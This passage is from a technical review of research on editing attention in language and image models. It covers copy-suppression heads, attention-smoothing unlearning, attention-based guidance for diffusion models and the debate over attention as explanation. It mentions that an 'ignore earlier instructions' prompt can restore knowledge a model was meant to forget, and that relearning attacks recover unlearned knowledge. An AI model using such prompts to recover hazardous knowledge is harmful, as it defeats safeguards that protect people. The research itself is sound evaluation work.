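The subject of the prompts also matters. More than half of GPT-2's original prompts are about vehicles or computers, and most of these concern the maker of a product. The product's name often includes the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007" or "Honda Aviator". Dotsinski and colleagues found that the edit made factual answers outnumber copied ones in only three subject categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. They conclude that the important heads differ by subject.

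Another explanation is that GPT-2 can often take the right answer from the subject itself. Campregher and colleagues separated the prompts whose subject contains the answer, which make up 62% of GPT-2's prompts, from the rest. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the fact in 71% of the first group but in only 23% of the second. It gave neither the fact nor the false attribute in another 45% of the second group, so it copied the false attribute in only about a third. The two heads still suppressed copying in these prompts, but GPT-2 lacked an easy source for the right answer.

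Some of the apparent recall of facts was therefore copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Pythia depends less on such hints. Only 29% of its prompts contain the answer, and in the rest the edit raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

### A different picture in Llama

Dotsinski and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model close to Pythia in size. One head, L27H20, provided most of the support for the copied word, while support for the fact was spread across many heads. Turning off L27H20 or multiplying the attribute's weight by 5 in the two heads that most favoured the fact raised factual answers only slightly, from 15% to at most 22%.

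This could mean that Llama spreads copying over more heads, or that the method picks the wrong heads, since converting a head's output directly into word scores ignores what later layers do with it. In Llama, the last layer alone accounts for about half of the two words' final scores. Spare copying heads that make up for a missing one would also explain the result. Doan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B still performed well without one induction head but not without three, so turning off several copying heads at once would be a better test.

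### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of a false word that the model is about to copy. They could do this because the word is false or because it is a copy. Ortu and colleagues' prompts can't show which, because the copied word is false in all of them.

Campregher and colleagues tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by making the first statement true, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Factual answers became steadily rarer as they strengthened the heads. GPT-2 gave the fact in less than 90% of prompts at a factor of 5 and less than 70% at 10. Pythia also fell below 70% at 10, mostly producing words such as "the" or "also" instead. The heads thus suppress true statements too, at least when strengthened this much.

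*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already given a more general account of L10H7, based on its behavior on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 tend to predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers call this copy suppression.

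To test how much of L10H7's behavior this description covers, the researchers kept only the head's attention to the earlier tokens that the model was already most inclined to predict, and only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' scores. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of L10H7's direct effect on the model's predictions. L11H10 has the same function and partly compensates when L10H7 is missing.

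The account also fits two kinds of prompt that don't depend on facts. When the prompt is made of repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the score of the token that an induction head would copy. The other kind is a sentence that first mentions two people, such as John and Mary, and then breaks off at a point like "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer, "John", is a copy from earlier in the sentence, and both heads lower its score. Earlier researchers who used such sentences called the heads "negative" because they worked against the right answer.

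Strengthening the same two heads would therefore make a model look more truthful on one set of prompts and less accurate on another. An experimenter who used only false statements could take the heads for fact heads, and one who used only the sentences about names could take them for a defect. McDougall and colleagues warn that a component can seem to have a task-specific job when it is doing something more general. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by testing the component on prompts where the two predict different results, as Campregher and colleagues did with true statements.

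What some heads do, by contrast, does depend on the subject. Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 in Pythia favours the copied word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all the prompts is almost zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so a search based on the average would miss it.

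## Flattened attention as a way to make a model forget

Unlearning means removing some of what a model learned in training while keeping the rest. Developers may want to remove a person's private data, a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Retraining from scratch without that material would give the ideal result, but it costs too much for a large language model.

Unlearning methods usually use a forget set, which contains text the model should forget, and a retain set, which is a sample of what it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the forget set as badly as possible. This objective has no end point, so the training often ruins the model. When asked about a forgotten author, one such model repeated the word "full". Zare Zade and colleagues instead train the model to imitate a definite target, a copy of itself with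 flattened attention.

### Learning from a flattened copy

Their method, Attention Smoothing Unlearning, has three steps:

1. Copy the model and divide every attention logit, in every head and layer, by a temperature τ above 1. The copy's weights don't change.
2. Run the copy on the forget set and record the probabilities it gives for each next token of the answers.
3. Train the original model, at its ordinary temperature, to give the same probabilities on the forget set, while a second objective preserves its behaviour on the retain set.

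The training objective is

loss = λ·KL(copy ‖ model) + retain loss

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's probabilities and the model's, averaged over the answer tokens. It is zero when the two match, so training has an end point. The retain loss is either the ordinary prediction error or the divergence from the original model's probabilities, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining.

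In the main experiments τ is 2.3, which corresponds to a scale factor c of 0.43. If a head gives one token 67% of its attention and ten others equal shares of the rest, this scaling lowers the first token's share to 27%. The final model runs without flattening, so it can forget only through changes to its weights.

A useful teacher has to lose facts but keep its grammar. To check whether the copy does this, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the tokens that carry facts in each answer, and compared the copy's prediction error on them with its error on function tokens such as "is" and "the". As τ rose, the error increased for both kinds, but much faster for the factual tokens.

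### What the models forgot

The main benchmark, TOFU, has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers started with a Llama 2 7B model that had learned about all 200 authors, then made it forget 10 or 20 of them. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better for both forgetting and retained ability.

| Method | 10 authors: retained | 10 authors: forgotten | 20 authors: retained | 20 authors: forgotten |
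|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.3 | 3.9 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 57.7 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| Refusal training | 75.2 | 60.9 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 75.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 46.0 |
| Attention smoothing | 74.2 | 77.8 | 73.3 | 78.2 |
| Attention smoothing with refusals | 76.2 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 86.8 |

Negative preference optimization is a milder variant of gradient ascent. Refusal training teaches the model to say it doesn't know, and maximum-entropy training moves it towards giving every token equal probability.

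Attention smoothing has the best balance of the single methods, but the forgetting score also depends on the variety of words in the output. The score is the harmonic mean of five measures, including word variety, so one low value can greatly lower it. With 20 authors to forget, the maximum-entropy model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.9%, compared with 13% for attention smoothing, but it scored far lower because its output was so repetitive.

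Fluent answers can also mislead. When asked for an author born in Astana on a certain date, the smoothed model named "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch" instead of Nikolai Abilov. A wrong name may be harder to spot than a refusal, which is a reason to prefer the combined method in the last row.

The advantage depends on the model and the test. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten authors to forget, attention smoothing averaged 72.9 over the two scores and maximum entropy averaged 72.7. But in a sequence of requests that eventually removed 90% of the authors, attention smoothing kept an average close to 75 while the averages of several other methods collapsed.

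Zare Zade and colleagues also made Llama 3 8B forget real people. The forgetting score rose from 36.8 to 79.6, while the score on questions about similar people fell from 61.4 to 55.8. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 75.5% to 68.8%, or to 63.9% with the other retain loss. Refusal training lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about two points.

### Too little and too much flattening

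At τ = 1 the copy behaves exactly like the original, so there is nothing to learn from it. At very high temperatures every head averages all earlier tokens equally and the copy writes gibberish, which almost always happened above τ = 4. The researchers found the usable range by doubling τ, up to a limit of 4, until the text broke down, and then narrowing the interval. They then tried values in that range for each benchmark and chose temperatures from 2.0 to 2.7.

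With ten TOFU authors, raising τ from 2.0 to 2.8 increased the forgetting score from 75.9 to 81.4 and lowered retained ability from 73.9 to 71.3. At 3.0, the forgetting score dropped to 75.7. The copy may have started to break down and give repetitive answers, which lower the score.

Small differences between temperatures mean little. Retained ability in the main result, at temperature 2.3, is more than a point higher than at either 2.2 or 2.4, which a smooth effect of temperature would not produce.

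### The theoretical argument

The proposed explanation is that a model recalls a specific fact by attending sharply to a few tokens, while grammar depends on a broad mixture. Zare Zade and colleagues turn this into a theorem with four assumptions:

- At a factual token, most of the attention falls on a small set of positions. Replacing it with uniform attention lowers the right token's lead over any rival by at least m.
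- At a function token, the score of the right token changes only slightly when the head's output changes.
- The original model gives each factual token a positive lead.
- Everything varies continuously with temperature.

They conclude that there is a range of temperatures at which the model forgets the facts and stays fluent. It forgets them above some temperature τ_F and stays fluent below another, τ_G. The range exists only if τ_F is no higher than τ_G, and the four assumptions don't guarantee that. The condition is also hard to meet, because τ_F has to be high enough for the fact that is hardest to forget, and τ_G low enough for the function word that is most easily disrupted. The measurements show only that flattening harms factual tokens more on average.

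The proof that τ_F exists has a gap too. Under its assumptions, uniform attention lowers the right token's lead by at least m, but the lead has no upper limit. If the lead is 5 and uniform attention lowers it by 2, the right token is still ahead by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as its nearest rival. No amount of flattening would then make the model forget. The proof also has to assume that the drop exceeds the original lead.

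The theorem also sets a weak standard for forgetting. It guarantees only that the right token's probability is at most 1/(1 + exp(m/2)), which is 27% for m = 2. That is low enough for another token to be more likely, but far above the probability of picking the right name at random.

### Would other damage do the same?

Factual tokens may be easier to disrupt than function tokens, whatever the kind of damage. In "born on the 7th of February", the word "of" can be predicted from the nearby words, but predicting the month requires knowing about the person. Adding noise to the residual stream or weakening the feedforward layers could also harm facts before grammar. A proper control would adjust each kind of damage until all of them raised the error on function tokens by the same amount, then compare the errors on factual tokens. Zare Zade and colleagues compare their method with other training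 objectives, but they don't compare their flattened copy with copies damaged in other ways.

Their closest comparison is on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. For this test, they trained the model to match the flattened copy's internal vectors at layer 7 instead of its output probabilities. The method they compare against, representation misdirection, pushes the model's vectors at that layer towards a fixed random direction unrelated to attention.

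| Zephyr 7B, accuracy | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Attention smoothing | 32.1% | 31.7% | 57.5% |
| Representation misdirection | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.0% |

The random target worked about as well, and the same was true in Mistral 7B. Flattening therefore has no clear advantage on this test, though the two methods may disrupt recall in different ways despite their similar scores.

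After unlearning, a model can also score low on multiple-choice questions and still give correct content in answers to open questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang et al., 2025) used both kinds of question to test twelve unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, though attention smoothing was not one of them. After representation misdirection, 16% of the open answers still contained the correct content, compared with 70% for the original model.

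Other kinds of teacher can also make a student forget. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is the same model with a prompt to withhold certain knowledge. The student's score on questions about Harry Potter fell from 40.0 to 6.0, and a new prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised it only to 7.3. The same new prompt raised the teacher's score from 4.5 to 37.6. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) builds its teacher by adjusting the model's output with two auxiliary models. Since a student can learn to forget from a teacher whose attention was not flattened, the student's forgetting provides little evidence about the role of attention.

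### Rewording and further training

Zare Zade and colleagues did not test their models on the reworded questions that TOFU supplies. *TULIP* (2026) reports that negative preference optimization produces much less forgetting on those questions. Attention smoothing might do better, because its training target doesn't depend on making one answer unlikely, but this is a guess.

MUSE is the closest they come to such a test. Its forget set consists of news articles or books, and it measures whether the model can answer questions about their content as well as whether it recites them verbatim. A model retrained without the forget set provides a reference.

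| Overlap with the forget set | Original | Attention smoothing | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, verbatim text | 57.9 | 8.8 | 20.2 |
| News, answers to questions | 64.4 | 46.8 | 32.8 |
| Books, verbatim text | 99.7 | 5.3 | 14.4 |
| Books, answers to questions | 47.1 | 28.6 | 30.3 |

On news, the smoothed model recited less than a model not trained on the articles, but it still answered many more questions about them. Reciting a text may need sharper attention than recalling its content. The training may also have taught the model mainly not to continue those passages. On books, the smoothed model both recited less and answered fewer questions than a model not trained on them, but a statistical test for whether the books had been in the training data still worked almost as well as on the original model.

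The researchers also didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, as it often does after unlearning. Fan and colleagues found that retraining on the forget set for 100 steps weakened forgetting, and that training on unrelated tasks also weakened it, but less. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods.

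There are reasons to expect the same here. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a student relearns much more slowly if it starts from random weights and learns from an unlearned model. Attention smoothing also uses a teacher and a student, but its student starts from the original weights, which contain the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why the starting weights matter. In its experiments on networks that learn logical clauses, erasing a clause often left the weights close to their earlier values, and later training on unrelated clauses could bring the erased clause back.

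A change to the prompt may be enough to recover forgotten answers. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied six other unlearning methods in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* and found that when a model forgot an answer, it had often stopped relying on the question's keywords. Telling the model to focus on those words recovered a substantial share of the answers. None of the six methods flattens attention, so unlearning in general can make a model lose focus on keywords.

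### Where the fact was

The flattened copy has the same weights as the original, and setting its temperature back to 1 restores everything it could recall, so flattening blocks recall without erasing anything. The experiments by Zare Zade and colleagues support the claim that recall needs reasonably concentrated attention. This is narrower than the claim in their conference poster that smoothing targets "the root cause of memorization", because the experiments don't show that attention stores the fact.

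The experiments on single layers don't settle this question either. At τ = 3, flattening one layer at a time raised the prediction error most for layers 3 to 8. A teacher with only layers 6 to 8 flattened worked nearly as well as the full one, with a forgetting score of 76.9 compared with 78.2 for 20 authors. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that shallow layers store facts.

But early attention also gathers the information needed to look up a fact. A name often spans several tokens, and a feedforward layer at the last token can retrieve facts about the right person only if attention has brought in information from the earlier ones. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that feedforward layers are mainly responsible for retrieving facts about a subject, from associations stored in the network's early layers. Flattening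 attention in the heads that combine the name's tokens would make this lookup fail even if the stored fact were intact.

Attention heads can also store facts outside the attention weights. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports knowledge in the value and output matrices, which flattening does not change. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), small transformers could store the same facts with more attention parameters and fewer feedforward ones, or the reverse.

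The WMDP experiment gives the best evidence about where in the final weights the forgetting lies, because training could change only the feedforward weights in layers 5 to 7. The model forgot even though its query, key, value and output matrices didn't change. A teacher with flattened attention can therefore make a model forget through changes to the feedforward weights alone. This doesn't prove that those layers held the facts, since changing them can also disrupt retrieval later in the network.

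For the main models, Zare Zade and colleagues don't report which weights changed most or whether attention became flatter. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of models unlearned by two other methods. They treat a feedforward layer as a store of vectors, each with a coefficient that sets how strongly it contributes to the output. Restoring the original vectors, five layers at a time, recovered almost none of the lost behaviour, scoring below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Restoring the original coefficients in the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and restoring attention outputs in later layers scored over 0.3 in one model and over 0.4 in the other.

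The low score is good evidence that unlearning barely changed the stored vectors in any one group of layers. The high scores are harder to interpret, because coefficients and attention outputs copied from the original model's run may already contain the answer.

A model can also be made to forget without much change in where it attends. *SIEVE* (2026) describes an unlearning method for vision-language models that suppresses the values attention passes on. In the last two layers, the attention maps stayed very similar to the original model's.

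## Flattened attention in image generators

Some image generators steer each picture away from what a copy with damaged attention would produce. Unlearning uses damaged attention in the opposite way, by training a model to imitate a copy with flattened attention.

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, a program called the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image and the sampler removes some of it, typically over 20 to 50 steps. Self-attention in the network lets patches of the image exchange information, which helps keep distant parts consistent.

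The results often have structural errors, such as extra legs on a zebra. Guidance reduces these errors by computing two predictions at each step, the ordinary one, ε, and a deliberately worse one, ε_bad:

guided prediction = ε + w(ε − ε_bad)

The guidance scale w sets how far to push the prediction away from ε_bad, and w = 0 means no guidance. If a number is 0.5 in ε and 0.3 in ε_bad, w = 3 gives 1.1, well above both. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever the worse prediction lacks. Classifier-free guidance, the standard method, gets the worse prediction by running the model without the prompt. This doesn't work when there is no prompt, so researchers looked for other ways to make a prediction worse.

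### Replacing the map or blurring the queries

*Self-Rectifying Diffusion Sampling with Perturbed-Attention Guidance* (Ahn, Cho and colleagues, 2024) replaces the attention map in chosen layers with the identity matrix. Each patch then puts all its attention weight on itself, so the head outputs the patch's own value vector and moves no information between patches. This is the opposite of flattening, since the attention weights have zero entropy.

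They chose this edit because queries and keys mostly determine an image's structure, while values carry its appearance. Leaving the values intact also keeps the vectors passed to later layers fairly similar to those they usually receive. In their examples, the worse prediction lacked features such as eyes, nose and tongue, and guidance strengthened them.

FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with text prompts, FID fell from 25.2 without guidance to 10.1 with the identity map. Classifier-free guidance gave 15.0, and the two together gave 8.7. The improvement in FID comes with less variety. In a model generating ImageNet pictures without class labels, FID improved from 26.2 to 16.2, but recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers, fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

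Smoothed Energy Guidance blurs the queries instead. Each patch's query becomes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' queries, with weights G(m) that sum to 1. Write a(i, j) for the logit between patch i's query and token j's key. Because a dot product is linear, the new logit is

ã(i, j) = Σₘ G(m)·a(i + m, j)

Blurring the queries therefore gives exactly the same result as blurring the logits across neighbouring patches (Hong, 2024, *Smoothed Energy Guidance*), and it takes much less computation.

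Averaging logits across neighbouring patches flattens attention where the patches attend mostly to different tokens. Suppose one patch has logits of 4 and 0 for two tokens, and its neighbour has 0 and 4. Averaging gives both patches logits of 2 and 2, so each splits its attention equally between the tokens instead of putting 98% on one. If both patches had logits of 4 and 0, averaging would change nothing.

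Unlike scaling, blurring can change which token a patch attends to most. If a patch has logits of 2 and 0 for two tokens and its neighbour has 0 and 4, averaging them gives 1 and 2, so the first patch now attends more to the second token. Blurring can even sharpen a patch's attention if that attention is flat and its neighbour's isn't. But ignoring the image's edges, blurring can't increase the variance of a patch's logits across tokens, averaged over all patches. With unlimited blur, every patch uses the average query, so all patches have the same attention weights, which can still be higher for some tokens than others.

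Hong tested several blur widths on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with text prompts but no classifier-free guidance. FID fell steadily from 53.4 without guidance to 41.8 at a width of 2, 29.3 at 10 and 26.2 with unlimited blur. The images also differed more from the unguided ones as the blur grew. Without prompts, unlimited blur gave an FID of 88.2, compared with 105.3 for the identity map and 129.5 for no guidance.

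### Damaging one head at a time

Both methods damage every head in a layer, usually in the middle of a U-Net, an older design that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are transformers with no coarse middle stage, so it is less obvious which layers to damage. The earlier ranking of the two methods also doesn't always hold in transformers. Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models*, adapted both methods to a transformer and, with text prompts, got an FID of 16.9 for blurring and 12.8 for the identity map.

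Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) damaged single heads instead, in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection* (published at NeurIPS as *Where and How to Perturb*). For each of the 576 heads in Stable Diffusion 3 (24 layers of 24 heads), they computed the worse prediction with an identity map in that head only, then generated images by moving away from that prediction.

Guidance with different heads gave clearly different images from the same prompt. Head 15 in layer 11 sheared the image, slanting its shapes. Other heads made the image darker or bluer, changed its texture, shadows or geometry, or improved the structure of objects. Damaging the shearing head together with head 10 in layer 1, which affects lighting, produced both effects, and damaging several "dark heads" made the image even darker. The evidence for these labels is mostly example images, without a count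 of how often each head has the same effect.

The results also varied between heads in the same layer. Damaging all of layer 3 or layer 13 gave poor images, but damaging certain heads in those layers gave good ones. Results improved when the researchers damaged only the heads whose images scored well on PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. This also helped in layer 8, where damaging the whole layer had already worked well.

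### Choosing and combining heads

To find useful sets of heads automatically, Ahn, Kang and colleagues built a search procedure called HeadHunter:

1. Generate images for a few prompts with each remaining head damaged in turn, along with any heads already chosen.
2. Score the images, for example with PickScore, and average the scores for each head.
3. Add the best heads to the chosen set, and repeat if needed.

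For general image quality they ran one round with 20 combinations of prompt and random seed, which takes 11,520 images, and kept the best 24 heads. Half of the combinations used the prompt "a photo of beautiful girl", and only one, an oak tree, didn't show a person. They then measured FID on 1,000 prompts from the COCO collection, so this test used neither the prompts nor the score from the search.

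Damaging six of these heads gave an FID at least as good as damaging all 24 heads in the best single layer. Damaging more heads helped up to a point, after which the images became too smooth and simple, especially with strong guidance.

This shows that damaging a whole layer is unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that these six heads are special. Damaging six random heads would also be milder than damaging 24, and milder damage alone may prevent oversmoothing. The researchers report no comparison with random sets of six heads.

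They also varied the strength of the damage directly, by mixing a head's own map A with the identity matrix I:

(1 − u)·A + u·I

With u = 0.5, a patch that gave itself 0.2 of its attention now gives itself 0.6, and all its other weights are halved. The best FID came at u = 0.5 with about nine heads, rather than with complete replacement. The comparison with whole layers is harder to interpret because the paper's appendix gives u = 0.25 for the general quality search, and it is unclear whether the whole-layer images used the same mild replacement.

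For particular styles, the researchers combined a style prompt such as "warm golden hour glow" with five descriptions of people, and added three heads in each of five rounds. One head gave only blurry, reddish images by itself, but added a warm tone once the set included heads that improved structure. The researchers would probably have rejected it if they had chosen all the heads in a single round.

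The heads chosen for quality were mostly in the early and middle layers. Only 2.9% were in layer 16 or later, compared with 24.8% of the heads chosen for style. These later layers contain at least a third of all heads, so both searches chose heads there less often than random selection would.

The style heads also worked on 50 descriptions that the search hadn't used. The table gives scores from three models that predict human judgements of images.

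| Guidance | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.66 | 5.37 | −0.591 |
| Classifier-free, w = 3 | 20.87 | 5.71 | 0.844 |
| Classifier-free, w = 6 | 20.92 | 5.80 | 1.063 |
| Chosen heads, w = 3 | 20.70 | 5.92 | 0.470 |
| Classifier-free and chosen heads, w = 3 each | 20.92 | 5.93 | 0.845 |

Classifier-free guidance therefore provides most of the gain over unguided images without any search. The chosen heads add mainly to the aesthetic score.

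### Flattening, sharpening and the identity map

Ahn, Kang and colleagues numerically compared three degraded attention maps: a uniform map, the map from the average query (Hong's unlimited blur) and the identity map. They applied each to whole layers and mixed it with the original map as above.

| Damaged map | FID | Recall | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 53.37 | 0.55 | 21.90 | 0.53 |
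| Average query | 53.33 | 0.53 | 21.89 | 0.50 |
| Identity | 56.15 | 0.48 | 22.19 | 0.65 |

The two flatter maps scored almost the same as each other. They had better FID and more variety than the identity map, which did better on predicted human preference. Each figure is the best of 80 combinations of layer, guidance scale and mixing strength, chosen separately for each measure, so a row doesn't describe a single setting. Small differences may come from this selection.

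The researchers tested temperature scaling only on example images. They found that both flattening and sharpening the attention in the worse prediction visibly improved the result. At first sight this is odd, since the two edits are opposites. Write ε(c) for the model's prediction at scale factor c, and let δ = c − 1. For small δ, the guided prediction is approximately

ε(1) − wδ·ε′(1) − ½wδ²·ε″(1)

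The middle term changes sign with δ. If only this term mattered, pushing away from a slightly flattened prediction would be the same as sharpening the model's attention. With w = 3, moving away from c = 0.9 would resemble running the model at c = 1.3, and moving away from c = 1.1 would resemble running it at c = 0.7. The last term has the same sign in both cases, so it can improve results with either flattening or sharpening. A model trained at c = 1 may predict worse at any other setting, and guidance then moves away from the resulting errors.

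Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues report scores for both sharpening and flattening attention, but they changed it in the text encoder, which processes the prompt, rather than in the image model. Their temperature multiplies the logits, so it equals c. Image quality and the match with the prompt generally improved as c moved away from 1 in either direction, while recall fell. Values below 1 gave the best match with the prompt, and values above 1 gave the best FID.

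Extreme sharpening and the identity map both put all of a patch's attention on a single token. Sharpening puts it on the token with the highest logit, which is often another patch, while the identity map always puts it on the patch itself. Suppose a patch's attention weights are 0.2 on itself, 0.7 on a matching patch and 0.1 on a third, and that the matching patch has a value of 1 and the others 0. The last column simplifies guidance by applying its formula, with w = 1, to the head's output instead of the whole model's prediction.

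| Attention in the worse version | Itself | Matching patch | Third patch | Head's output | Output after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| Extremely sharp | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.40 |

When a patch's best match is another patch, the identity map is more like flattening than sharpening. The identity map and flattening both reduce what the patch receives from its match, so guidance away from either increases it, while guidance away from extreme sharpening decreases it. The identity map and extreme sharpening are the same only for patches that match themselves best.

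In Stable Diffusion 3, image patches and prompt words share the same attention heads, so a strict identity map would cut each patch off from the prompt as well as from other patches. *RadAG* (2026) adapts the method to such models by letting patches still attend to the prompt's keys.

### From a guided image to a head's function

Suppose guidance with one head makes images darker. The formula implies that damaging that head made the prediction lighter, so the intact head must make it darker than a head with an identity map would. This evidence about the head's contribution is indirect, and it depends on the kind of damage, since guidance away from a sharpened version of the same head might make images lighter.

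Guidance also magnifies the head's contribution. The formula is equivalent to

ε_bad + (1 + w)(ε − ε_bad)

so at w = 5, the study's default for its example images, the difference between the intact and damaged predictions counts six times. The sampler repeats this over 20 steps, each starting from an image that earlier steps have already altered. A head that shears the picture under guidance need not normally shear anything. It might help to set the angle of lines, and distort them only when its contribution is far too strong.

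Setting w = −1 would be a more direct test, because the guided prediction then equals ε_bad. If images from the damaged model lost a particular kind of lighting while everything else stayed the same, that would be better evidence that the head normally produces that lighting.

Better images are also weak evidence about attention specifically, because other kinds of damage improve them too. In Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues' comparison of methods for generating images without prompts, taking the worse prediction from an early, undertrained version of the same model lowered FID from 101.5 to 39.5, while the identity map gave 41.5 and blurred queries gave 37.8. Rajabi, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens inside the network instead of editing attention maps, and report in *Token Perturbation Guidance for Diffusion Models* that this improved FID nearly twofold in SDXL without prompts.

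The kind of damage still matters. Ahn, Cho and colleagues damaged one layer's attention map in five ways, using the same guidance scale each time. Replacing the map with the identity map gave the best FID, 32.3. Blurring it gave 35.5, two kinds of random masking gave about 40, and random noise gave 62.8. But they didn't control for how far each method moved the prediction, so the ranking may partly reflect the strength of the damage rather than its kind.

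As controls for their claims about heads, Ahn, Kang and colleagues compared head guidance with no guidance, whole-layer damage and classifier-free guidance, tried new prompts, and repeated the style experiments on FLUX.1. They also generated images with an empty prompt to check whether the style came from the heads or the words. Heads chosen for styles such as line art or cubism still produced some of the style, but others, including those chosen for a psychedelic style, depended on the style prompt.

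The evidence lacks a comparison with other heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) argues that an effect should exceed the effects of random heads and of heads from the same layer, measured on data not used to choose the heads. The tests on new prompts meet only the last condition.

More direct experiments support the idea that some heads in image generators specialise. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), removing one head's attention to the words for a spatial relation lowered the share of images with the right relation from 67% to 33%. Removing other heads had negligible effects. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) reports that suppressing the 5% of heads most sensitive to a concept was enough to remove that concept from the image. In a model with 57 blocks of 24 heads, that is about 68 heads.

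Sharpening attention in the main prediction is also more direct than guidance, because the image comes from the edited heads themselves. *UltraImage* (2025) does this to generate images larger than the model's training images, where attention can become too diffuse. *SEGA* (2026) describes the method as using each head's entropy to set a sharpening factor. The method sharpens heads with local patterns strongly to improve detail, and heads with global patterns only mildly to preserve the overall structure.

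*Guidance Ends When Reading Ends* (Kim, 2026) works inside the attention layer, pushing ordinary attention towards a sharper form that gives weak matches no weight. This made images fit their prompts better, but Kim applies it only to the image's attention to the prompt, because earlier work found that making attention between image patches this sparse degrades the image.

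## What a scaling edit can and cannot show about cause

In most of the cases so far, researchers rescaled or reweighted attention, saw the model behave differently, and drew a conclusion about what that attention normally does. Part of the conclusion is safe. If an experimenter runs the same prompt twice and changes only one head's scale factor, that change caused any difference in the output. It is much less safe to go from "rescaling this head changed the behaviour" to "this head's attention pattern does this job", because other explanations can fit the same result:

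- The tokens' values are nearly interchangeable, so what the head passes on matters but where it attends does not.
- The edit produces internal states that no ordinary input produces, and the model reacts to them erratically.
- Later heads and layers respond to the edit, either making up for it or going wrong because of it.
- Sharpening moves weight onto the attention sink, which shrinks the head's output, so the edit merely turns the head down.
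- The experimenter tried many heads or scale factors and kept the one that gave the best result.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about a similar inference before large language models existed. They often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. A single attention layer averaged the LSTM's vectors for the words, and a final layer made the prediction from that average.

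"Attention is not Explanation" argues that if attention explains a prediction, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, which is how much the prediction changes for a small change in the word's input. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball.

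"Attention is not Explanation" also tests the idea that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. The test shuffled the weights 100 times for each text while holding the words' vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but shuffling the weights typically changed its output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals found a set that concentrated on "was" and gave essentially the same prediction.

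Interchangeable values probably explain much of this. An LSTM's vector for "was" also contains information from the words around it, so it may already convey that the review is negative. Jain and Wallace suggest this explanation, and when they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. On medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few words reveal the diagnosis, shuffling the LSTM's attention weights changed the prediction a lot, as expected. Transformers can have the same problem, since a value vector after the first layer may contain information from many tokens.

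Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The search picks new weights for each text separately and bypasses the part of the model that computes them, so it doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. They ran several tests of their own:

1. They trained the LSTM with uniform attention. On two news datasets it did almost as well as with learned attention, so they dropped those datasets. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
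2. They trained an adversary, a single model that imitates the original's predictions on all texts while attending as differently as possible.
3. They gave the weights from each model to a simple network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights point to useful words.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

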